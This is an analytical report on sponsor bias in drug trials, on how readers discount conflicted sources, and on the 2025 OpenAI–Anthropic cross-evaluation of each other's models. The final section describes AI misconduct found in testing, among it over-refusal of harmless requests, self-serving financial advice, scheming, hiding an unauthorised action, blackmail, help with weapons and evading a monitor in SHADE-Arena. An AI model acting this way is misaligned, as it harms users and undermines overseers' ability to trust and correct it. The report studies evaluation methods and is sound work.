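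Files at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) give more direct evidence. A company that wants to use a trial to win approval for a drug gives the FDA information before the trial starts and again when it finishes, so researchers can compare what companies told the regulator with what appeared in journals. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) made this comparison for 24 trials of eight antipsychotics. Four were never published in a journal, and the FDA had judged three of those four to be negative or questionable, compared with five of the 20 published trials. With so few trials, that difference could be chance. An earlier study by Turner's group found a stronger pattern in antidepressants, where selective publication and reporting nearly doubled the apparent share of positive trials and inflated the drugs' apparent effect by a third.

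### What changed after registration

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered in advance, so that failed trials would leave a record. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect is 0.22 for trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 for later ones. The effect is close to zero among trials registered in the main American registry, but these make up only 12% of the sample, and their difference from other trials is less certain statistically.

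Registration may not explain the whole decline. In 2007 a US law began to require companies to report the results of many trials, attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, and the decline was gradual. Still, a decline is what we would expect if selective publication caused most of the effect, because registration makes missing trials visible.

The register allowed Oostrom to find 163 trials and notice that results from most of them were missing, but a register does not force anyone to publish. Oostrom cites an estimate that fewer than half of the trials covered by the 2007 law complied with its reporting rules. As of 2020, the government had never fined anyone for breaking them.

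*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, which covers more recent trials from 2013 to 2015, found more favourable outcomes with for-profit than with nonprofit funding in several fields, including cancer and neurology. It did not compare identical treatments, so the reason may be that companies fund treatments that work better.

### Results that point the other way

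The best evidence against a general sponsorship effect comes from trials of antipsychotics, the drugs that Heres and colleagues studied. In *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?*, Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024) analysed 183 trials that compared two active drugs. They mainly examined whether blinded trials give different results from open ones, in which doctors and patients know who is taking which drug, but they also checked whether either kind favoured the sponsor. On overall symptoms, the main outcome, the estimated average advantage for sponsored drugs in blinded trials was zero, with a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.04 standard deviations, so any true advantage is probably very small. In open trials the estimate was 0.27, but the interval of −0.08 to 0.62 is compatible with either no bias or a large one.

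Other outcomes did favour sponsors. In both kinds of trial, sponsored drugs did better on "negative" symptoms, such as withdrawal and lack of emotion, and on levels of prolactin, a hormone that some antipsychotics raise. In blinded trials, patients on sponsored drugs also had less need for medicine to treat movement problems, a common side effect. Leucht and colleagues ran many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

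These findings conflict less with those of Heres and colleagues than they first appear to. Leucht and colleagues pooled the measured outcomes, while Heres and colleagues asked which drug an abstract seemed to favour. If two drugs tie on overall symptoms, an abstract can still emphasise whichever other outcome makes the sponsor's drug look better. Leucht and colleagues also excluded unsuitable doses from fixed-dose trials, which would have removed some of the unfair comparisons that worried Heres and colleagues.

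*Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics* (Johnsen and Jørgensen, 2008) reviews trials designed to resemble everyday treatment, including some funded by drug makers. In a trial funded by AstraZeneca, its drug quetiapine tied with risperidone on overall symptoms but did better on depression. In one funded by Eli Lilly, its drug olanzapine tied with risperidone on symptoms but did better on several measures of quality of life. In another AstraZeneca trial, however, a secondary result favored the competitor's drug, with olanzapine reducing symptoms such as delusions more than quetiapine did.

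Oostrom's evidence is also weaker for antipsychotics. The sponsorship effect is 0.09 in antipsychotic trials, which is not statistically significant, compared with 0.22 in antidepressant trials. The difference between the two is not significant either, so the effect may be smaller for antipsychotics, or there may be too few trials to detect it.

Evidence from other fields is mixed:

- **Heart disease:** *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of a treatment's effect in cardiovascular trials. Only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, though, so it could easily have missed one.
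- **Surgery:** *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies, of which five found a link and six did not.
- **Animal research:** *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports the opposite of a sponsorship effect in its title. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached a conclusion that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 without it.

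A sponsorship effect is therefore well supported for antidepressants, at least before 2005, but much less certain in general. There is even less evidence on harms, which makes the findings hard to apply to AI safety evaluations. Cochrane found only four papers that compared how often industry and other studies reported favourable results on harms, and their combined estimate is compatible with a large difference in either direction. An article in the James Lind Library describes a study by Chan and colleagues that compared 274 Danish trial protocols with the reports that followed. Researchers were less likely to report harms publicly when significant harm was more common. This is evidence of selective reporting about safety, but it does not show that sponsors caused it.

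### What carries over to AI models

Several of the ways a sponsor can influence a drug trial also exist in AI testing, and they are a better guide than Oostrom's figure for judging developers' safety scores. The size of the effect varies too much, even between types of drug, to justify cutting every developer's score by half.

A developer that publishes a comparison table chooses which rival models and versions to include, much as drug companies choose weaker competing drugs for their trials.

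In AI evaluations, the nearest equivalent of a drug's dose is elicitation, such as the choice of prompts and tools. Heres and colleagues suggest that a company running a drug trial ask its competitor to recommend the dose of the competitor's drug. The same approach would work for an ordinary AI benchmark, because the competitor wants its model to score as highly as possible. It would work badly for a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, because the model's developer would prefer a low score and has a reason to recommend weak settings. Somebody else has to choose the settings for that kind of test.

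Of the problems with drug trials, unpublished results are the most directly relevant to AI testing. A late-stage drug trial takes years and costs $35 million on average, whereas a developer can run many AI tests in an afternoon, change the prompt and run them again. This makes selective reporting easier in AI than in medicine. Checking results is also easier, because anyone with access to a public model can repeat a published test on it if the tester has released the questions and settings. Hardly anybody can afford to repeat a drug trial just because they doubt its results.

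Outsiders have no equivalent of the FDA's files that would let them compare the tests an AI developer began with the ones it published. Turner's studies and Oostrom's estimate of the missing trials both depended on a record that the companies did not control. Pre-registration would provide such a record for AI, but a developer could run a test privately first and register it only after seeing the result. That is much harder with a drug trial, which needs new patients each time.

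AI models also change much faster than drugs. Prozac is the same molecule that the FDA approved in 1987, so a trial from 1995 can still be compared with one from 2010. The antidepressant trials in Oostrom's data typically took four years from registration to publication, and an AI developer would have replaced its model several times in that period. Nobody will be able to run 17 trials of the same two AI models over 15 years. To measure a sponsorship effect in AI, researchers would need the developer, a rival and an outside evaluator to test the same version of a model within the same few weeks and publish every run.

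## How much people discount interested sources in experiments and surveys

Researchers test whether readers discount studies by interested sponsors by showing them the same study with different funders and comparing their reactions. Most of these experiments asked doctors or nurses about invented drugs, and the results conflict.

### Doctors and company-funded trials

In the best-known experiment, doctors clearly discounted trials funded by drug companies. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, had 269 American internists (specialists in adult medicine) read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low rigour, and the funder was given as a drug company, given as the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), or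 left out. Each doctor read three summaries, which together covered every level of rigour and every kind of funding.

The doctors recognised the better trials and were more willing to prescribe drugs because of them, but they trusted a trial of any design less if a company had paid for it. According to Science-Based Medicine, a blog that quotes the results at length, naming a company as the funder, rather than naming no funder, cut the odds that a doctor would see the trial as highly rigorous by 37%, the odds of confidence in its results by 29% and the odds of willingness to prescribe the drug by 32%. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug after reading a summary with no funder, about 40% would do so after learning that a company had paid. The estimates are rough, and the true cut in the odds of prescribing could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. The gap between company and NIH funding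 was wider, and doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

Two features of the design may have enlarged the effect. According to the New England Journal of Medicine blog post *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. The company-funded summaries also reported that the lead author was financially involved with the company, so the doctors may have been reacting to that as well as to the funding.

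Two experiments that did not tell doctors their purpose detected no discount. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) had 395 Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a trial of vinquerine, an invented antipsychotic, and rate its credibility from 1 to 10. About half of them read that a company had funded the trial and that its second author was a consultant for the company. The rest saw no mention of funding. The average rating was 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. The confidence interval suggests that disclosure lowered ratings by half a point at most.

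The trial's outcome made more difference. The psychiatrists rated the summary's credibility at 4.29 when vinquerine beat an established drug and had few side effects, and at 5.10 when it only equalled that drug and had important side effects. Some suspicion of good news is sensible, since journals publish too much of it. But the psychiatrists were no more suspicious of good news when a company had funded the trial, and they gave the company no extra credit for reporting bad news.

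Later in the survey, the same psychiatrists mostly agreed that a drug company can influence results (8.0 out of 10 on average) and that its funding makes results less valid (6.9). Yet those who agreed most strongly were no more likely to doubt the company-funded summary, so people can distrust companies in general without discounting a particular result.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, took summaries of 75 real company-funded trials with favourable results, disguised the drugs and authors, and showed one summary to each of 354 French general practitioners. Compared with summaries that mentioned no funding, average confidence in the conclusions, on a scale of 0 to 10, was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the company and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' ties to the company. Both differences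 could be due to chance. But the researchers designed the experiment to detect only large effects, and their figures are compatible with a fall of up to 1.3 points.

### Hidden authors and mixed partnerships

Clinicians reacted far more strongly when they learned that a company had hidden its role. In ghostwriting, a company's writer drafts a paper and an academic appears as the author. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave 50 clinicians at an American hospital one of two accounts of a study of an invented antidepressant for children. In one, a government agency funded the research, and the professor in charge took no industry money and wrote the paper with colleagues. In the other, the professor earned about $100,000 a year consulting for the manufacturer, and an uncredited medical writer wrote the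 paper. On average, clinicians rated the study's credibility at 24 out of 35 after reading the first account and 15 after reading the second. None of the ten physicians who read the second account would recommend the drug.

That experiment could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the ghostwriting. Lacasse, Leo and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge of undisclosed corporate authorship (“ghostwriting”) reduces the perceived credibility*, therefore tested ghostwriting alone, on 67 nurses. Average credibility again fell, from 22 to 15, but the nurses seem to have lost more trust in the people behind the study than in its data. Ratings for honesty fell from 4.5 to 2.5 on a seven-point scale, while ratings for accuracy fell only from 4.2 to 3.7, which could be chance. Nurses who knew about the ghostwriting estimated that the drug had helped 48% of patients on average, and the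 others estimated 54%, which could also be chance. Many nurses apparently disapproved of the authors but still used their numbers, though an experiment this small could have missed a moderate effect on trust in the data.

Ghostwriting is closer to a developer secretly shaping an outside evaluator's report than to a developer publishing its own test results in a system card, which carries the developer's name. Lacasse and Leo also declare an interest, since both belong to Healthy Skepticism, an organisation that works against misleading drug promotion.

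A company's open participation can also make people suspicious of joint research. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told 526 American adults, recruited online, about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The study's partners were one or more of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit. Each participant saw one of the 15 possible combinations and rated how fair the research would be on a seven-point scale.

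Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points on average, and adding other partners recovered only some of the loss. Kellogg's alone scored 3.64, Kellogg's with Purdue scored 4.23, and all four partners together scored 4.56. Every combination without Kellogg's scored at least 4.86. In a second experiment, in which 627 people rated a planned study of genetically modified grain, Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.73 points, but the four-way partnership scored about as well as the weakest combination without the company. The nonprofit was the only partner that clearly raised ratings for fairness in both experiments.

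Besley and colleagues then asked other participants to explain their views of the trans fat study. Of the 120 whose line-up included Kellogg's, 69% described the company as a problematic partner, and one wrote that "the results would be completely invalid in my eyes". If people see AI testing the same way, a developer that tests its model with an outside evaluator will gain some credibility, but probably less than if the evaluator worked alone. However, the participants were judging a plan, with no results and little information beyond the list of partners.

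### Payments, data and unwelcome results

The most detailed measurements come from economics. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues surveyed academic economists and 1,500 American adults in autumn 2023 for *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025). Participants rated how far they believed a research finding, then learned about a conflict of interest and reported how it changed their trust. Trust fell by 28% on average. For findings in economics, it fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones.

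These percentages are rough because Barrios and colleagues converted participants' answers into numbers, counting a conflict that "somewhat" undermined trust as a 20% fall and one that "seriously" undermined it as a 50% fall. Comparisons between conflicts are more reliable than the averages because the same conversion applies to all of them.

The amount of money made surprisingly little difference. Trust in a study of a trading strategy fell by 37% when its author had received a $10,000 consulting fee from a company that used such strategies, and by 44% when the fee was $1 million. Control over the research mattered more. Trust in a study of digital payments fell by 52%, the largest fall in the survey, when a credit card company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper before publication. When the company had waived that right, trust rose by 12%. Economists accounted for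 nearly all of that rise, as the public's trust rose by only 3%, which could be chance.

Participants also made some allowance for whether a result suited the company. In a study of ride-sharing that used a company's private data, trust fell by 27% if the results favoured the industry and by 13% if they did not. Worry about bias towards the industry is no reason to distrust a result that hurts it, so the 13% fall may instead reflect the reasonable worry that nobody else can check private data.

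In a test on another topic, economists and members of the public read a study of whether higher taxes help economic growth, then learned that its author had earlier written a book arguing that they do. Economists trusted the study 5% less if it agreed with the book and 4% more if it contradicted the book. The public trusted it 19% less in both cases. If people treat AI companies the same way, a developer that admits a flaw in its own model, or reports that a rival's model is safe, will persuade experts more than the public.

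Economists were less sceptical of paid authors in their own field. Financial economists cut their trust in the trading study by 15% when its author had received $1 million in fees, while economists who specialise in competition between companies cut theirs by 36%. For a study of supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, competition specialists cut their trust by 23% and financial economists by 39%. Barrios and colleagues infer that researchers underestimate bias in their own field. AI researchers may likewise be too lenient towards tests by developers whose staff they know.

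### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Readers | What they learned | Compared with | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 US internists | Company funding and lead author's financial tie | No funder named, or NIH | Lower |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | Company funding and second author's consulting | No funder named | No detectable change |
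| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French general practitioners | Company funding, with or without authors' ties | No funder named | No detectable change |
| Lacasse and Leo | 50 US hospital clinicians | Consulting income and ghostwriting | Government funding, no industry money | Much lower |
| Lacasse and colleagues | 67 US nurses | Ghostwriting | Ordinary authorship | Much lower |
| Besley and colleagues | 526 and 627 US adults | A food company among the partners | Other partners only | Lower |
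| Barrios and colleagues | Economists and 1,500 US adults | Various conflicts of interest | Same reader's trust beforehand | Lower by 28% on average |

The studies probably disagree partly because the conflict was more noticeable in some than in others. The internists knew the experiment was about disclosure, and each saw three different funding lines. Barrios and colleagues also told participants the purpose, then asked directly how each conflict changed their trust, which invites people to report a change. They argue that stating the purpose could equally have shrunk the effect by making participants wary before they learned of any conflict. Besley and colleagues left out anyone who couldn't identify the partners. The Dutch and French doctors, however, each read only one summary, with a line or two about funding that some may have skipped.

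The studies also disclosed different things. People reacted much more strongly to secret authorship, which is a deception, than to an openly declared grant. Lacasse and Leo's readers saw the professor's conflicts before the medical content, so they had the conflicts in mind from the start. Journals normally disclose conflicts at the end.

The samples also differ in country, profession and date. Dutch psychiatrists may care less about funding than American internists, but nobody ran the same experiment on both groups, so the effects of nationality or speciality can't be separated from the effects of the design.

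Another explanation is that readers may suspect company funding before it is disclosed, a possibility Barrios and colleagues include in their mathematical model. Suppose readers value a company-funded finding at 60% of an independent one. If they assume every study is independent until told otherwise, disclosure cuts their trust by 40%. If they already assume that nine in ten drug trials are company-funded, they value an unlabelled trial at 64% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100), and disclosure lowers this to 60%, a cut of only about 6%.

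The experiment with Dutch psychiatrists ruled out a cut of 40%, which would have lowered their average rating by 1.9 points, but it was too small to rule out a cut of 6%, which would have lowered it by about 0.3 points. The American internists' answers also fit this explanation, because they trusted NIH-funded trials more than trials with no named funder, as if they partly suspected that a company had funded the latter.

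The same may be true of AI. People reading a system card already know that the developer wrote it, so an experiment that only reminded them of this might find no effect even if they discounted the results heavily. A better test would attribute the same results to the developer for some readers and to an outside evaluator for others.

### Whether the discount is the right size

Kesselheim and colleagues thought the internists might be too sceptical. They argued that a trial's rigour should be the main guide to its credibility, and that a funder has less room to influence a large, blinded, randomised trial than a loosely designed one. They worried that doctors would ignore good evidence, as when many readers of a leading journal dismissed a large, well-designed trial partly because industry had paid for it.

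The opposing argument is that a rigorous trial can still mislead if the company hides others like it. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that readers cannot see withheld data, unpublished failures or ghostwriting, so it is rational to trust company trials less to the extent that these problems are more common in them. The evidence on missing drug trials supports this view, so discounting company trials at every level of rigour is reasonable in principle, though the internists' answers can't show how large the discount should be.

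Barrios and colleagues tried to calculate the right discount for one case, using research on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Every paper by central bank staff found that the policy had a significant effect on output, compared with half of the papers by outsiders. A reader who knows this and expects 60% of papers on the subject to come from central banks should trust a paper's finding 16% less after learning that central bank staff wrote it.

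The nearest case in the survey was a researcher who had been an expert witness for the US Justice Department. Trust fell by 8% when participants heard nothing about payment and by 21% when they heard that the researcher had received $400,000. So the public and economists together reduced their trust by roughly the right amount. The comparison is rough, though, because an expert witness's job is quite different from a central banker's, and because the calculation treats the whole gap between central bankers and outsiders as bias, when some of it may come from different data or methods.

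What people do may also differ from what they report in a survey. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between papers with and without conflicts of interest in two economics journals. They also cite a study by Leuz and others, which found that disclosing an author's conflict made a digest of important research for family doctors 7% to 16.5% less likely to include a paper. Barrios and colleagues estimate from their survey that a conflict makes a paper 39% less valuable to readers, after allowing for the conflicts that readers already expected. They suggest that the digest's figure is too low because colleagues hesitate to punish powerful authors. Alternatively, people may discount less when they have to use the evidence, as the nurses in Lacasse and colleagues' study seemed to do.

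### Who Americans want to test AI

Polls about AI show a strong preference for outside testing. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a nationally representative survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American technology policy group. The survey asked who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before their release, and 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose each company.

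These figures add up to 157%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer. At least 9% must have wanted both independent experts and companies to run tests, and the 37% who chose companies did not necessarily think self-tests were enough. Still, more people supported letting companies test their own systems than letting them write their own rules, which only 16% supported.

That survey came before the June 2026 wave, in which Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that trust in AI remained low and largely unchanged among 3,152 adults, although more of them described themselves as knowledgeable about it. But people can distrust AI without distrusting the companies' test results. Someone could believe a system card and distrust the model because of what the card reports.

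The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June 2026 for *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), with a margin of error of 2.8 points. It asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models, while the two were in a public dispute over a new model. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%. The other 56% chose neither, so the result is weak evidence of trust in the government. Party loyalty may also have affected the result, since Republicans favoured the government, then led by a Republican president, by 38% to 9%.

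Respondents to the same survey agreed much more about outside review. 89% said developers should have to let independent third parties review their most powerful models, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. An equal share wanted developers to publish their own safety test results, so people seem to see self-tests as worth having but not enough. Many were also suspicious of developers' motives, with 43% saying AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies and only 9% saying they were genuine attempts to protect the public.

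These questions don't measure how people would treat a particular finding. Somebody who wants independent experts to test AI may still accept a developer's claim that its model refuses 98% of harmful requests, just as the Dutch psychiatrists accepted a company's trial while agreeing that companies influence results. The polls also don't distinguish between a developer's good news and its bad news. They covered only developers, governments and independent experts, so they don't measure how much people would trust one developer's test of another's model.

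### The missing experiment on AI

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people see the same AI safety result attributed to the developer, a rival or an outside evaluator. Indirect evidence comes from research in several industries, cited by Brundage and colleagues, in which auditing made companies' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. This suggests that an outside evaluator's name would help, but the size of the effect is unclear, and the research concerns auditors rather than rivals.

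Verasight did run one randomised test of whether naming a source changes people's answers, though on a political proposal. It asked people whether AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told some that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. If about half the sample saw each version, a five-point gap could be chance. The gap was larger among Republicans, 59% against 48%, but that comparison involves fewer people. Even a real effect would show only that voters react to a politician they like or dislike, not that they doubt a measurement because of who made it.

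An experiment on AI safety results would not be hard to run. Researchers could show each participant one favourable or unfavourable result about a model and attribute it to the model's developer, a rival, an outside evaluator or nobody. Participants would then estimate the model's true refusal rate, which would show whether they adjust the published figure in the right direction when a rival has something to gain. With 400 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups. The total of 3,200 participants is about as many people as Gallup surveyed in June 2026.

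## AI developers testing their rivals' models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and each company published its findings on 27 August. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date. The exercise is probably still the fullest public record of how competing developers behave when they test each other, partly because each company reported some results that favoured the other.

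### What each company tested

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI tested those two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models. Both companies used the other's public API, the interface that software developers use to send prompts to a model, so they tested the models themselves rather than products such as ChatGPT, which can add instructions and safety filters. Each company relaxed some of its API's filters so they wouldn't block the tests.

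Anthropic concentrated on how models behave in long, difficult conversations. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals, to play users in invented scenarios. They based their scores on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. The ordinary Claude Opus 4 graded the conversations as the judge model, usually without being told which model it was grading.

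OpenAI (2025) tested four kinds of behaviour. It checked whether a model keeps to the instructions of the business deploying it when a user tries to talk it out of them, which OpenAI calls respecting the instruction hierarchy. It also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. To measure hallucination, it asked obscure factual questions and checked how often the models made up answers. Finally, it tested whether the models would scheme, for example by giving them an impossible programming task and checking whether they claimed to have finished it.

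The two companies did not have equal access to each other's models. OpenAI could read the reasoning that Claude wrote out before answering, and published extracts. Anthropic couldn't run any test that relied on reading the OpenAI models' reasoning, because that text was private.

### Whose interests the findings served

Neither company's results all pointed its own way.

| Finding | Tester | Company it favoured |
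|---|---|---|
| o3 behaves as well as the best Claude models, or better, on most tests | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4 reports wrongdoing to outsiders slightly more often than the other models | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 help with harmful requests more readily than Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| o3 refuses harmless requests more often than Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic |
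| Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 are especially prone to encouraging users' delusions | Anthropic | Neither |
| Claude is best at putting a business's instructions above a user's | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| o3 and o4-mini make up more facts than Claude | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Claude refuses up to 70% of factual questions | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Claude resists jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | OpenAI |
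| o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 scheme least | OpenAI | Neither |

Anthropic's praise for o3 is its clearest finding against its own interest. Its praise for o4-mini is less clear, because Bowman and colleagues describe both models in their summary as at least as well aligned as Claude overall, but group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in their main findings as worse on many measures. o3 also did no better than the Claude models in one experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4 questioned each model in 50 open-ended investigations.

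The finding most favorable to Anthropic was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. Given a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that encouraged them to comply, these models helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials, make methamphetamine and plan attacks on sporting events. A simple request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as OpenAI's o3.

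OpenAI's own tests support that result, which readers would otherwise have good reason to be suspicious of because it came from a competitor. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to the models in about 20 variations each, and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied much more often than its own reasoning models or the two Claude models. It said its system cards had already reported the same weakness. The two companies had opposite interests and used different methods, so their agreement is strong evidence that the weakness was real.

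Each company's refusal results made the other's models look overcautious. Anthropic found that o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI found that Claude refused as many as 70% of questions in its hallucination tests. The figures are compatible because Anthropic counted refusals of harmless requests in scenarios designed to look risky, while OpenAI asked for obscure facts with web browsing switched off. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to name the building where a well-known Indian YouTuber had married, though Claude Opus 4 answered.

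Whether a 70% refusal rate is a fault depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In one of OpenAI's two hallucination tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. If that ratio were one to one, a model that refused 70 questions out of 100 would get 15 right and 15 wrong, while a model that answered all of them would get 50 right and 50 wrong. A student preparing for a quiz might prefer the model that answers everything, while a doctor checking a dose would prefer the one that gives fewer wrong answers. OpenAI credited Claude with recognising its own uncertainty and admitted that o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more, but it also complained that so many refusals made Claude less useful.

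### How the tests favoured one side

Both companies used their in-house tests with few changes, and warned readers against exact comparisons. The resulting distortions did not always favour the tester.

A test that a developer builds to expose its own models' faults can make a competitor's models look better than they are. In OpenAI's test of conflicts between a business's instructions and a user's, Claude was given prompts that human red-teamers had already used successfully against particular OpenAI models. OpenAI said it expected Claude to do well because the prompts had been found this way. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Claude's strong result, the most prominent finding that OpenAI reported against its own interest, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though Claude also did well on tests of keeping a secret from the user. On the easier of these,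 Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores.

The scheming tests may have favored Claude in the same way. OpenAI designed them with the outside evaluator Apollo Research, and developed nearly all of them by trying to catch its own smaller reasoning models scheming. It ran each of the 13 scenarios 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Claude might have done worse than OpenAI's models on scenarios that weren't developed this way.

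Anthropic's set-up handicapped OpenAI's models more directly. In many of the scenarios, models could use tools, such as a command line or an email program. OpenAI's API has a dedicated format for calling tools, but Anthropic had built its system around Claude and made every model write its tool calls as ordinary text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations, most often claiming to use a tool and then ending their turn without doing so. Bowman and colleagues thought this problem complicated the results on deception and self-preservation but made little difference to those on misuse.

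A developer's testing software can make a rival's model look safer by hampering it. One of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful one, and measures how often it completes the harmful one without a monitoring model detecting it. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, which on its face suggests that Claude is more dangerous. But Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own software, which did not carry the models' hidden reasoning over from one turn to the next. The result is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's models are safer, even though it appears to go against Anthropic's interest.

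Anthropic may also have handicapped its own models by testing Claude with extended reasoning switched off, while o3 reasoned at every turn. OpenAI's results suggest that reasoning usually helped, but not always. When OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Claude Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. The published results don't show how much of o3's good performance was due to this difference in settings.

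Grading errors also lowered Claude's scores. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, an automatic grader often misclassified polite redirections as compliance. One prompt asked how a landlord could disguise discrimination against families and disabled people. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Claude Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants and said that they must apply equally to everyone. OpenAI's staff read many such cases and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models in that test.

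This correction may be better evidence of good faith than any of the headline results. OpenAI had a result in its favour, did extra work to check it, and then told readers not to rely on it. Some of the gap was real, though, because Claude was more vulnerable to harmful questions phrased in the past tense, such as which tactics for promoting racism had once worked best.

### Whether cooperation softened the reports

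The companies agreed to the exercise, exchanged results, and then published on the same day. Bowman and colleagues say the exchange was meant to prevent major misunderstandings in how each company had used the other's models. That is a sensible precaution when testers know their own models far better than a competitor's. But the exchange also let each company ask for gentler wording while it still held unpublished results about the other. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell whether either company did so.

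Even if the companies softened their reports, they included a good deal that was embarrassing to their rivals. Anthropic described GPT-4.1 explaining how to turn anthrax into a weapon. In another scenario, GPT-4.1 put a 68-year-old widow's money into risky funds that would earn her adviser higher fees, although she needed a steady income. OpenAI published Claude Opus 4's reasoning about how to explain an unauthorised change to its computing quota without admitting to it.

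Selective reporting is harder to rule out than soft wording. Each company chose from its own collection of tests, and readers don't know which tests it left out or why. Anthropic disclosed one omission. It gave no scores for deception and self-preservation because its auditor often failed to set up the scenarios properly and its judge model failed to track what had happened in them. That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic decided to omit the scores after reading the conversations, and pre-registration would have removed doubt about its motives.

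The timing also made it easier for both companies to accept criticism. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, so Anthropic's criticisms applied to older models. OpenAI did not dispute them. It replied that the misuse findings broadly matched its own priorities, and that GPT-5 was better on misuse, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and hallucination. Anthropic replied similarly, reporting that Claude Opus 4.1, which it tested after the exercise, had improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy. Both companies could use a competitor's criticism to promote a newer model. An unfavourable report on an unreleased model would have been a harder test of their openness.

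The reports are good evidence about the behaviour that both companies found, such as the older GPT models' vulnerability to misuse, but much weaker evidence for ranking the models. They also can't show that either company would report a serious danger in a competitor's new model, since neither claimed to have found one.

### Testing a rival without an agreement

Developers also test competitors' models without a joint plan. Before the joint exercise, Anthropic ran its agentic misalignment study, which put models from several developers in fictional situations that gave them a motive to do harm. Depending on the scenario, a model could blackmail someone, leak confidential documents or deny emergency medical care to a dying adversary. In their account of the joint exercise, Bowman and colleagues report that in that study OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved badly about as often as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet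 models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o about as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, or slightly less often.

The reasoning models seemed to do better, with o3 resorting to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. But Anthropic had to change the scenarios to test those two models, so their scores are not comparable with the others. It had also written the scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind, which could have made any competitor look good. And models that avoided blackmail sometimes misbehaved in other ways. For these reasons, Bowman and colleagues treat the study as proof that all the models would do such things under some conditions, not as a measure of which was worst. Anthropic has also worked to release the test materials, so that a developer that disputes its score can run the test itself.

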